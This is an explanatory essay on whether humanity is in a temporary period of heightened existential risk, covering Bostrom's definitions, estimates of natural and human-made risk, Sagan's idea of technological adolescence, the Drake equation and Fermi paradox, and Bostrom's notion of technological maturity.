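# Technological adolescence and technological maturity: is humanity passing through a temporary period of heightened existential risk?

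## Existential risk and how it changes over time

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "technological adolescence" for the period in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned to live safely with that power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes humanity as moving towards technological maturity, a level of capability close to the highest attainable. Many people who study threats to humanity's future draw on both ideas and hold that the present is unusually dangerous, but that the danger will pass if humanity can get through it. Judging that view requires knowing which disasters count, how likely they are now, and how likely they were before.

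### Which disasters count

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the usual definition of an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom deliberately refers to intelligent life rather than only *Homo sapiens*, so our descendants could change enough to count as a new species without that alone being an existential catastrophe.

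The word "permanent" excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers, however terrible. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, but Bostrom points out that it and the two world wars barely show on a graph of world population. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because history could continue after the lesser war. Under Bostrom's definition, the lesser war is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuild, so whether it counts as one can depend on what happens centuries later.

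Researchers use a looser term, global catastrophic risk, for events that seriously damage human well-being across the world. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) note that the term has no single precise definition and that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction. For example, one team of modellers estimates that famine after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, while another predicts much less soot and a milder outcome. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with later threats.

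The word "desirable" also introduces a value judgement into the definition. Critics say that Bostrom's vision of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement for remaking human nature through technology, and that most people today would not share that vision. Extinction is easier to agree on, which is one reason many surveys ask only about extinction.

### Natural and human-made risk

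Asteroids and supervolcanoes already threatened people 100,000 years ago, while the dangers from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence are new. The evidence about natural hazards is much better, because humanity has a long record of surviving them and almost no record of surviving the dangerous technologies it has invented.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed a constant annual rate μ of extinction from natural causes, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). They then asked how high μ could be before 200,000 years of survival, a cautious estimate of the age of *Homo sapiens*, became too improbable to believe.

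At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000. Per century, the three limits are roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. These are upper limits on the total natural risk, including hazards that nobody has thought of.

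Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how survivorship bias affects this calculation and found that the effect is usually small. The bias could arise because nobody would be here to do the calculation if our ancestors had died out, so any species that can do it might find a long past behind it, whatever the true risk. But where extinction rates are very high, the few lineages that survive to produce scientists tend to do so early, and those scientists look back on a short past. In the simplest model, the bias shifts the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly observers tend to emerge.

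The argument fails if observers need a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible. Art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have been quite flexible. Evidence from other species also supports the argument. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the extinction rates of mammals in the fossil record fall below the upper bound.

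The ceiling does not cover dangers that have grown. The researcher Seth Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, cautions that a natural shock might do more harm to a fragile modern civilization than it did to early humans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise concede that a government could mistake a small asteroid strike for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

Humanity's 200,000 years of survival put no limit on the risk from weapons and other new technologies. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war somewhere between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, Kennedy's odds imply that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the most cautious upper limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but it shows that even a small human-made risk can far exceed the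 natural one.

### Risk per century

Most of the debate uses per-century risk, the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century if none has happened before it. If that probability is *r* and never changes, the chance of getting through *n* centuries without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 20% a century, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for five centuries and about 1% for twenty. At 0.01% a century, it is about 99.95% for five centuries and 99.8% for twenty.

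Nobody can therefore consistently believe that the risk is 20%, that it will stay there, and that humanity probably has a long future. Someone who believes in both the high risk and the long future must also expect the risk to fall. The fact that a long future depends on lower risk is a reason to hope the risk will fall, but it isn't evidence that it will.

Bostrom uses "probability" here to mean the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In his example, an empty cave is risky for someone who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. A risk can therefore change because people learn something, even if the world outside stays the same.

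The estimated risk from a hazard can change as scientists learn more about it, even if the hazard itself stays the same. Asteroids at least a kilometre across strike the Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 for an average century. Astronomers have now traced the paths of 95% of them, which has lowered the estimate for the coming century to 1 in 120,000. Estimates of overall risk can also rise when scientists discover a hazard that already existed, and such a rise should not count as evidence that humanity's own powers have made the world more dangerous.

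### How high is the risk now?

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% existential risk for this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question. He added that the estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

One widely cited figure comes from an informal questionnaire given to participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median guess of 19% for the chance of human extinction before 2100. By cause, the medians were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom), 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results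 with a grain of salt, because they had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and expected several cognitive biases to be at work. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risk, so their views may not represent those of well-informed people in general.

The other familiar number is one in six, which Toby Ord, a co-author of the survival study, gave in *The Precipice* (2020) as the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century. It is one person's considered judgement, informed by his estimates for particular dangers, including one in ten for AI that does not share human aims, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and smaller chances for many of the others. Ord intends the figures only to get the order of magnitude right. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to see some guesswork in them, and report criticism that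 his figures for pandemics and climate change are too high. One in six is close to the 19% from the 2008 poll, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because the two figures come from much the same intellectual circle. Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the poll.

The most recent expert survey on catastrophe from all causes is a wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15%, assuming that AI progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so the 15% includes events far less severe than extinction.

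In a 2022 tournament, forecasters who were asked about both catastrophe and extinction by 2100 thought extinction much less likely. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with a proven record on short-range predictions, gave 9% and 1%. If the 2026 panel thinks along similar lines, its 15% for catastrophe would imply a chance of extinction of a few per cent or less. The total existential risk would be somewhat higher, because it also includes existential catastrophes without extinction.

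A much larger survey, which the research group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, covers AI alone. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at such venues.

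The median also doesn't show how widely the respondents disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that the answers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the same survey were 1% and 25%. The disagreement is larger between groups chosen for their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

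Researchers probably can't estimate existential risk much better at present. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that some of the events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and many scenarios involve several interacting dangers. Estimates vary widely even in physics. Before the American particle collider RHIC opened, published estimates of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe ranged from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000.

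Bostrom argues that when an analysis yields a very small probability, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden mistake may be larger than the probability itself, in which case most of the real risk comes from the possible mistake. Uncertain estimates do not justify treating existential risk as negligible, or treating a figure of 20% as a measurement.

### Three claims in one

The idea that humanity is in a temporary dangerous period usually combines three claims: existential risk has risen, it is now high, and it will later fall and stay low. People who accept one claim often assume the others, but each needs its own evidence.

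The claim that existential risk has risen is the easiest to defend. Humanity's long survival suggests that natural risk is very low, and human-made dangers add to it. But even a steep rise can leave the risk modest. If total risk rose fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.5% a century, humanity would still have about a 97.5% chance of surviving the next five centuries.

Whether the risk is high now is a separate question, and the answer depends on the contested estimates above. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls the belief that it is high "existential risk pessimism" and, for concreteness, takes the risk to be 20% this century. He distinguishes this belief from the "time of perils hypothesis", named after a phrase of Sagan's, which holds that the danger will last for a few centuries and that the risk will fall to a low level if humanity survives them.

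Neither the headline figures nor the survival record supports that later drop. The Oxford poll and the 2026 panel stop at 2100, and Ord's one in six covers a single century, so a forecaster could accept all these numbers and still expect the next thousand years to be just as risky. The risk was low in the distant past because nobody knew how to build the dangerous technologies, and humanity is unlikely to lose that knowledge without a disaster. Extrapolating from the rise alone would, if anything, lead someone to predict a further rise, since new technologies keep arriving. A forecast that the risk will fall therefore needs to explain what would reduce it.

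We also need to explain what would keep existential risk down after it falls, and the risk must be very low for humanity to be likely to survive long term. A drop from 20% to 1% per century would be an enormous improvement, but at a steady 1%, the chance of surviving another hundred centuries is only about 37%, compared with about 99% at a steady 0.01%.

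## Sagan's technological adolescence

Sagan came to the idea of technological adolescence by trying to estimate how many civilizations in our galaxy might be sending radio signals. The answer depends heavily on how long civilizations last. If nearly all destroy themselves within decades of inventing radio, hardly any exist at the same time, but if even a small share survive the early danger and then last for billions of years, there could be millions. Sagan therefore had to judge whether the danger of self-destruction is permanent or temporary, and he did so in print as early as 1963.

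### How long civilizations last

In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake held a small conference at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for intelligent life elsewhere. For its agenda he wrote an equation that breaks the problem into parts:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that are able and willing to communicate. R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the number of planets in each system that suit life. fl is the share of those planets on which life starts, fi is the share of planets with life on which intelligence evolves, and fc is the share of planets with intelligent life on which an advanced technical civilization develops. L is the average number of years such a civilization lasts.

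The terms before L, multiplied together, give the number of new civilizations per year. Multiplying that by L gives the number in existence at any one time, just as a hospital that admits ten patients a day and keeps each for five days has about fifty patients. Astronomers can hope to measure the early terms, but nobody can measure L, because the only technical civilization we know of is our own, and it hasn't ended.

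In *The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations* (1961), the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner estimated how long technological civilizations last. He gave a 65% chance that a civilization destroys itself, or all life on its planet, within about a century, and a 35% chance that it declines or loses interest in technology after ten thousand years or more. He gave no chance that it lasts indefinitely. The average lifetime came to about 6,500 years, nearly all of it from civilizations that avoid destroying themselves. The most likely outcome, a 60% chance of self-destruction after 30 years, adds only 18 years to the average.

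Sagan thought this far too pessimistic, and responded in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963). He estimated that ten stars form each year, that each has on average one planet suited to life, that life always starts there, and that intelligence and then technology each follow in one case out of ten. That makes one new civilization every ten years, so N is L divided by ten. The galaxy would then hold fewer than ten civilizations if they destroy themselves within a century, but more than ten million if they learn to live with themselves and last more than 100 million years. Sagan guessed that at least a few per cent succeed and took ten million years as the average lifetime for all civilizations, which gives a million of them.

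The paper contains the time of perils hypothesis, though not under that name. Sagan wrote that if a civilization survives for more than a century after it becomes able to communicate, "it will be unlikely to destroy itself afterwards". He did not say where the figure of a century came from. He argued that such a civilization might last because it would prevent its own genetic decline, its technology would cope with geological change, and it might even outlive its sun. These are reasons to think that natural causes would not destroy an advanced civilization, but they don't explain why it would stop being a danger to itself. The closest he came to explaining that was to suggest that political differences between nations might be permanently settled.

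Sagan brought the subject to general readers in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (Shklovskii and Sagan, 1966), an expansion of a book by the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii. Sagan added about as much material as the original contained.

### Adolescence and the time of perils

In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, published in *Smithsonian* magazine in May 1978, Sagan called the dangerous stage "the period of technological adolescence we are now passing through". He hoped that a message from an older civilization might contain instructions for avoiding technological disaster, "for a passage through adolescence to maturity". He seems to have used "maturity" to mean stability and long life, and did not define it by what a civilization can build.

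Sagan used the comparison loosely. In the same article he contrasted people who think the world system has become unstable and will soon collapse with people who think humanity "is still in its childhood" and will soon grow up. He used childhood and adolescence to mean the same thing, and did not say when either begins or ends. Critics have since questioned whether a civilization resembles a growing person at all.

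The best-known version of the phrase comes from the 1997 film of Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985). A panel asks the astronomer Ellie Arroway what single question she would put to the aliens, and she says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. The scene and its wording come from the screenplay, though people often credit the line to Sagan's book. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, draws on the film's version when he uses the question. Sagan died in December 1996, before the film came out.

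The phrase "time of perils" comes from a later book, *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which Sagan imagined the same history happening on many planets. Some civilizations "safely pass through the time of perils", while others are less lucky or less prudent and perish. In a footnote he mentioned a civilization that has "survived its adolescence", so he evidently used both expressions for the same stage.

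### Ten civilizations or ten million

Sagan's fullest calculation is in a chapter of *Cosmos* (1980), the book that accompanied his television series. He rearranged Drake's equation so that it begins with all the stars in the galaxy and ends with the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has a technical civilization, rounding as he went.

| Factor | Sagan's value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
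| Stars in the galaxy | 400 billion | 400 billion stars |
| Share of stars with planets | 1/3 | 130 billion planetary systems |
| Planets per system suited to life | 2 | 300 billion planets |
| Share on which life starts | 1/3 | 100 billion living planets |
| Share of those that produce a technical civilization | 1/100 | 1 billion planets |

Sagan estimated that a technical civilization has appeared at some time on about a billion planets in the galaxy. To find how many have one now, he needed the last factor, the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has a technical civilization. The Earth has had radio astronomy for a few decades out of a few billion years, which is less than one part in 100 million. If our civilization destroyed itself tomorrow, no other replaced it, and this were typical, about ten technical civilizations would exist in the galaxy at any time.

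He then supposed that 1% of civilizations "survive technological adolescence" and last as long as their planets or stars. This raises the average fraction to about 1/100, because the 99% that fail add almost nothing to the average, and the number of living civilizations to about ten million. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Many Aliens Are in the Milky Way?*, the 14 December 1980 episode of the television series drew the same contrast, giving a range from "a pitiful few" to millions.

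The astronomy and biology are the same in both cases, so Sagan concluded that the main uncertainty "comes down to economics and politics" and what we call human nature.

The figure of ten million, however, also requires civilizations to be extraordinarily safe after they survive adolescence. Suppose the survivors face a steady risk of 0.01% per century, the lowest of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits on natural risk. They would then last 10,000 centuries, or a million years, on average. If a planet lasts ten billion years, that is one ten-thousandth of its life, and the galaxy would contain about a thousand surviving civilizations at any time. For it to contain ten million, the risk would have to fall to roughly one in 100 million per century.

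Sagan offered this as an alternative to consider and did not argue that risk would fall so far. He also allowed that evolution might repair the damage from a disaster over billions of years, and that the planet might then produce another civilization. This would add to the number of civilizations in the galaxy but would not bring back the one that had ended.

L in his calculation also measures how long a civilization uses radio, which is slightly different from how long it survives or avoids existential catastrophe. A civilization might stop using radio because everyone has died, because the survivors of a catastrophe never rebuild, or because it loses interest in radio.

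### How the danger arises

*Pale Blue Dot* explains most clearly why a civilization would become a danger to itself. Intelligence evolves because, up to a point, it helps a species survive. Intelligent beings then discover that nature follows laws and that experiments can reveal them. That knowledge can save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. All of this happens very fast compared with the billions of years before it. The civilizations that survive are those that "place limits on what may and what must not be done".

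The argument also assumes that the power arrives before the limits do. Otherwise a civilization could become careful as fast as it became powerful, and the dangerous period would never begin. Sagan recognized this possibility in 1963, when he imagined worlds where nations settle their conflicts and form a planetary government before anyone invents weapons of mass destruction. He had two explanations for why the weapons came first on Earth.

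In *Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), the last episode of *Cosmos*, Sagan listed "propensities for aggression and ritual, submission to leaders, hostility to outsiders" among the evolutionary baggage that humans carry. He thought that we had also inherited compassion, love for our children and a desire to learn from history, and that it was uncertain which set of traits would prevail.

The other explanation is ignorance. Among other examples, Sagan noted that nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not understand the worldwide effects of a nuclear war until 1983. Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s, but no one discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. In each case people lived with the danger for about forty years before they recognized it. Sagan thought the technologies then under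 development probably posed other unrecognized dangers, perhaps more serious ones.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Research can shorten the delay between an invention and the discovery of its dangers. That was nearly enough for CFCs, since a worldwide ban was taking effect within fifteen years of that discovery. But knowing the dangers of nuclear weapons has not stopped governments from building them. Sagan said in the television series that every thinking person fears nuclear war and every technological nation plans for it. Governments understood very well what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, but each kept building them because its rivals had them.

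Sagan returned most often to the danger of nuclear war. All the bombs dropped on cities in the Second World War had the force of about two million tons of TNT, the same as a single large warhead in 1980. By then the world's arsenals came to more than 10 billion tons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had aimed warheads at over 15,000 targets. In a later commentary, which the blog post *Our Technological Adolescence* dates to the tenth anniversary of the series, he warned that some 50,000 nuclear weapons remained and that a tiny fraction of them could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust from burning cities would disrupt the climate worldwide. He also named the thinning of the ozone layer and greenhouse warming as dangers.

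By 1994 Sagan's list of dangers included weapons made with molecular biology, the mass extinction of other species, and the technology for deflecting asteroids, which someone could misuse. Most of these, including nuclear war, would be unlikely to kill everyone. Sagan said that in a full nuclear exchange "not everyone would be killed" by the blast, the firestorm and the immediate radiation. Some of his dangers are better evidence that a technical civilization could collapse than that its species would die out.

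Sagan thought that the critical time would last a few centuries. Someone who arrived on Earth at a random moment in its past or future would have less than one chance in ten million of landing in it. He used this to answer the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had estimated humanity's future from its age alone by assuming that there is nothing special about the moment at which we ask. On that assumption, there is a 97.5% chance that we are not in the first 2.5% of humanity's history, so the future should be at most 39 times as long as the past. This gives an upper limit of about 8 million years. Gott's lower limit, for which he claimed the same reliability, was 12 years.

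Sagan found the argument unsatisfying, because we know more about humanity than its age. For the first time, a species is able to wipe itself out and to leave its planet. He therefore expected the near future to be more dangerous than Gott had calculated and the distant future, if humanity reaches it, to be brighter. Our unusual situation is a good reason to distrust Gott's limits, but it doesn't tell us whether the future will be better.

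### What would end the period

In Sagan's view, technological adolescence ends when people control the dangerous technologies, because he did not believe they could give them up. In *Pale Blue Dot* he considered a return to simple farming under a strict authority that would limit new knowledge, but he thought it would be unstable. People would still envy and compete, someone would eventually seize a local advantage, and the rulers would abuse their powers until others rebelled. He thought a return to hunting and gathering would be worse, because the Earth could feed at most a few tens of millions of hunter-gatherers, and reducing the population to that level would require the catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent. Either society would also be helpless against a large asteroid.

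Sagan wanted changes in government, industry, ethics, economics and religion within decades or even years, and admitted that this might be too difficult. He drew hope from history, pointing out in the television series that slavery had lasted for thousands of years and had almost entirely disappeared within two centuries. In *Cosmos* he hoped that humanity would soon unite the planet peacefully. He also wanted people to settle other worlds, so that a disaster on one world would not wipe out humanity.

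Sagan argues that envy and competition would eventually break a ban on advanced technology. If so, they could also break the bans on particular weapons that he favors instead. A narrow ban is easier to keep, since people lose much less by obeying it, and the agreement on CFCs shows that governments can sometimes manage one. But holding for fifty years isn't enough, because the limits kept by Sagan's ten million civilizations would have to hold almost perfectly for billions of years.

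The American nuclear strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin were less hopeful than Sagan. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, they wrote that "Man's capability for self-destruction cannot be eradicated–he knows too much!" and called controlling it "the eternal challenge". Sagan agreed that the knowledge is permanent, but he believed a civilization could learn to control its power well enough to effectively end the danger, though he had no example of one that had done so.

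### What one message would show

Sagan argued that a radio signal from another civilization would teach us something invaluable before we decoded a word of it: "it is possible to live through technological adolescence". The sender would probably be far ahead of us, because a society even slightly behind ours would have no radio telescopes, and one only just ahead would be a remarkable coincidence, given how long civilizations might last.

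The argument is fairly strong as a proof that survival is possible, though it depends on the sender's age. A signal from a civilization that had invented radio fifty years earlier would show only that someone else had reached the dangerous stage. Even a much older sender might no longer exist. Sagan estimated that the nearest civilization would be about 300 light-years away, so its message would be about 300 years old when it arrived, and an automatic transmitter could keep running after its builders had died.

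We would learn little about our own chances of surviving technological adolescence from receiving another civilization's message. Civilizations can transmit only while they or their machines still exist, so a listener would not hear from those that had already destroyed themselves. In Sagan's optimistic case, 99% of civilizations destroy themselves, yet at any moment the galaxy contains about ten million long-lived civilizations and about ten short-lived ones. Practically every message would come from a survivor, and a listener who took the senders as typical would wrongly conclude that nearly all civilizations survive.

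Still, a message from another civilization would be strong evidence against the view that practically none survive. A search would almost certainly find nothing if there were only ten civilizations among 400 billion stars, but it might well succeed if there were ten million. Astronomers couldn't use the message to tell a survival rate of 1% from one of 50%, though, unless they also knew how many civilizations had ever begun.

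The contents of a message might help more than the fact that it was sent. Von Hoerner expected advice on avoiding self-destruction to be among the first things that civilizations tell one another, and Sagan hoped for the same. However, Sagan later suggested, in the footnote on civilizations that have survived their adolescence, that they might deliberately stay silent, because young civilizations that knew of them might make less effort to protect their own future.

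### What silence shows

No message from another civilization has arrived, and Sagan sometimes saw this silence as a bad sign for humanity. In his 1978 article he wrote that if a comprehensive search failed, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters. Two years later he told his television audience that the lack of obvious signs of extraterrestrial intelligence makes us wonder whether civilizations like ours inevitably rush to self-destruction.

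Sagan thought there was still too little evidence to draw a conclusion. By 1978 astronomers had examined fewer than 1,000 stars, about 0.1% of the effort he thought necessary, and he called despair "quite premature". Astronomers have searched many more stars since then. In *Pale Blue Dot* he listed self-destruction as one possible reason why nobody has visited us, but he preferred a simpler one, that space is vast and other civilizations have not reached us yet.

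The economist Robin Hanson made the pessimistic inference more rigorous in *The Great Filter* (1998). He started from the lack of visible signs that anyone has colonized our part of the universe, which is harder to explain than a lack of radio messages. Even a single civilization spreading from star to star could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's history. So at least one step on the path from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. Hanson called whatever almost always blocks this path the Great Filter.

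The filter may lie behind us, perhaps because life almost never starts or almost never gets beyond single cells. Or it may lie ahead, in which case nearly every civilization that reaches our stage fails to go further. Our existence does not show that the early steps are easy, because observers can exist only on a planet where all of those steps happened.

In *Where Are They?* (2008), Bostrom hoped that spacecraft would find no life on Mars. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, the origin of life could hardly be the improbable step, so the filter would more probably lie ahead of us. More complex Martian life would be worse news, because it would rule out more of the early steps as the filter.

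A simplified calculation shows how much depends on those early steps. Suppose the sky could be empty only because technical civilizations almost never arise or because they almost always end before anyone can see them. Suppose also that either explanation would be enough, that the two are independent, and that you initially give early ending a probability of 50%. If you were certain that civilizations arise often, seeing an empty sky would raise the probability of early ending to 100%. If you gave a 50% probability to their almost never arising, it would rise to 67%. If you gave that a 90% probability, it would rise only to about 53%.

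Science News' *Self-destructive civilizations may doom our search for alien intelligence* reports an estimate by the astronomers Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice that 36 communicating civilizations exist in the galaxy, with a range from 4 to 211. They suggested that hearing from none of them would be a bad sign for how long ours will last. Their estimate assumes that other suitable planets produce intelligent life much as the Earth did, which rules out the main alternative explanation for silence, that intelligent life rarely arises. Without that assumption, silence is only weak evidence that civilizations are short-lived.

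Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that our failure to detect other civilizations seems puzzling mainly because people, like Sagan, put single guesses into Drake's equation and treat them as known. They illustrated the mistake with a galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which nine conditions must all hold for a star to have intelligent life. If each condition has exactly a one in ten chance, the expected number of inhabited systems is 100, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If instead the chances are unknown, and each could equally well be anything from zero to one in five, the average is still 100, but the probability that the galaxy is empty is about 21%. A few very low chances are enough to leave the galaxy empty, but the average stays high because other combinations produce a crowded one.

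When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges that reflect what scientists know, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the galaxy (53% to 99.6%, depending on the method), and perhaps even in the observable universe. Most of the uncertainty concerns how easily life begins, where plausible estimates differ by many powers of ten. Silence should therefore mainly lower our estimate of how often life begins and have much less effect on our estimate of how long civilizations last.

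This result depends on the ranges they chose, and better knowledge of the origin of life could change it. If biologists showed that life starts easily and that intelligence usually follows, the pessimistic reading of the silence would become much stronger. Bostrom's worry about Mars and the reply of Sandberg and his colleagues are compatible, because both depend on how hard the early steps are.

Civilizations might also survive without our detecting them. Sagan suggested that older civilizations might leave younger ones alone, or lose interest in travel, which he joked might be an urge that only "adolescent" civilizations have. More recently, Vinn (2026) argues in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that a sufficiently advanced intellect might not need a technological civilization at all. Such explanations are hard to believe as a complete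 answer because they have to apply to nearly every civilization, since a single one that spread or broadcast widely would break the silence. But any chance that survivors are undetectable makes the silence weaker evidence that no civilization survives.

Self-destruction can explain an empty galaxy only if almost no civilization escapes it. Many Worlds' *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self Destruct?* (2017) describes the possibility that intelligence brings with it an instinct for unsustainable expansion and self-destruction. David Grinspoon, the planetary scientist whose book the article discusses, does not share this view. If civilizations have arisen on a billion planets, as Sagan supposed, even a 1% survival rate would leave ten million survivors. For none to survive, the rate would have to be below about one in a billion.

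It is hard to see how nuclear war or a damaged ozone layer could destroy nearly every civilization, since some would surely be luckier or more careful than others. Bostrom thought that a filter ahead of us would more probably be a discovery that nearly every advanced civilization makes and that destroys nearly all of them. Humanity could still destroy itself in a more ordinary way. A danger that kills half of all civilizations would do almost nothing to explain why we haven't detected any, but it would give us only an even chance of surviving.

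## Bostrom's technological maturity

Sagan hoped that humanity would reach maturity but did not define it by a civilization's capabilities, as Bostrom does. In 2013, Bostrom defined a civilization as technologically mature when its capabilities bring its economic productivity and its control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". He classifies existential catastrophes by how they relate to this level and thinks existential risk might be very low once humanity has reached it safely.

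### How advanced a mature civilization would be

Economic productivity here means how much a civilization can get out of its resources, however few it has. Bostrom expects a newly mature civilization to start with a single planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. It can't expand faster than light, so it might need billions of years to acquire even 1% of the resources it could eventually reach.

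Control over nature includes control over human bodies and minds. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) considers what would happen if medicine could control ageing. Someone who kept a 20-year-old's risk of dying could expect to live for about a thousand years.

The maximum is whatever the laws of physics would let humanity achieve with unlimited time and no disasters. Nobody knows exactly what that is, but researchers can sometimes show from established physics that a machine is possible long before anyone can build it, a method that Eric Drexler calls "theoretical applied science". Such studies can show that a civilization is immature by identifying possible technologies that it doesn't yet have, but they can't easily show that it is mature, because there may be others that nobody has imagined.

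The words "close to" mean that a civilization can be technologically mature without having made discoveries that are possible but hardly worth the effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, which discusses Bostrom's later work, gives the example of science that requires a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way.

In Bostrom's examples, a technologically mature civilization could presumably settle space on a large scale by sending out automated, self-replicating probes. It could also redesign human biology and build extremely powerful computers to run emulations of whole human brains, as well as entirely artificial minds that are sentient and superintelligent.

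Bostrom explains in a note that the civilization only has to be able to develop and deploy these things easily and quickly if it decides to, so it doesn't need to have built any of them. A civilization of superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent whatever was missing would therefore count as mature. This means a civilization could reach maturity soon after it develops superintelligence, long before it sends a probe to another star. A community of farmers who kept such machines in reserve and never used them would also count as mature.

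Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what life would be like at technological maturity if everything went well. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it wisely, so that human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose and human nature becomes fully malleable. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) describes two of its examples, tiny robots that exercise people's bodies while they sleep and AI that edits new knowledge and skills directly into their brains.

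In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said that humanity could in principle gain most of these abilities, perhaps almost all, without advanced AI. He thinks AI is the far more realistic route, because without it programmers would have to write separate software for every intellectual task in the economy. He also said that no amount of economic growth could satisfy two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. People in a mature civilization could therefore still have something to compete over.

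### Four ways to fail

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, according to whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology for good |
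| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably bad | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Hostile extraterrestrials conquer a flourishing civilization |

Extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature. If humanity fulfilled a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out because the universe could no longer support life, Bostrom would call that an "existential success".

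Civilization could stagnate by collapsing and never recovering, by levelling off far below maturity, or by going through an extremely long series of collapses and recoveries. Bostrom thinks a permanent collapse needs a special explanation, because survivors would probably rebuild eventually, even after a nuclear war. The disaster might destroy a resource they need, or tiny groups might know how to bring down any civilization and nobody could erase that knowledge. A permanent levelling-off also needs a cause, such as a regime that uses constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain to make its own overthrow impossible.

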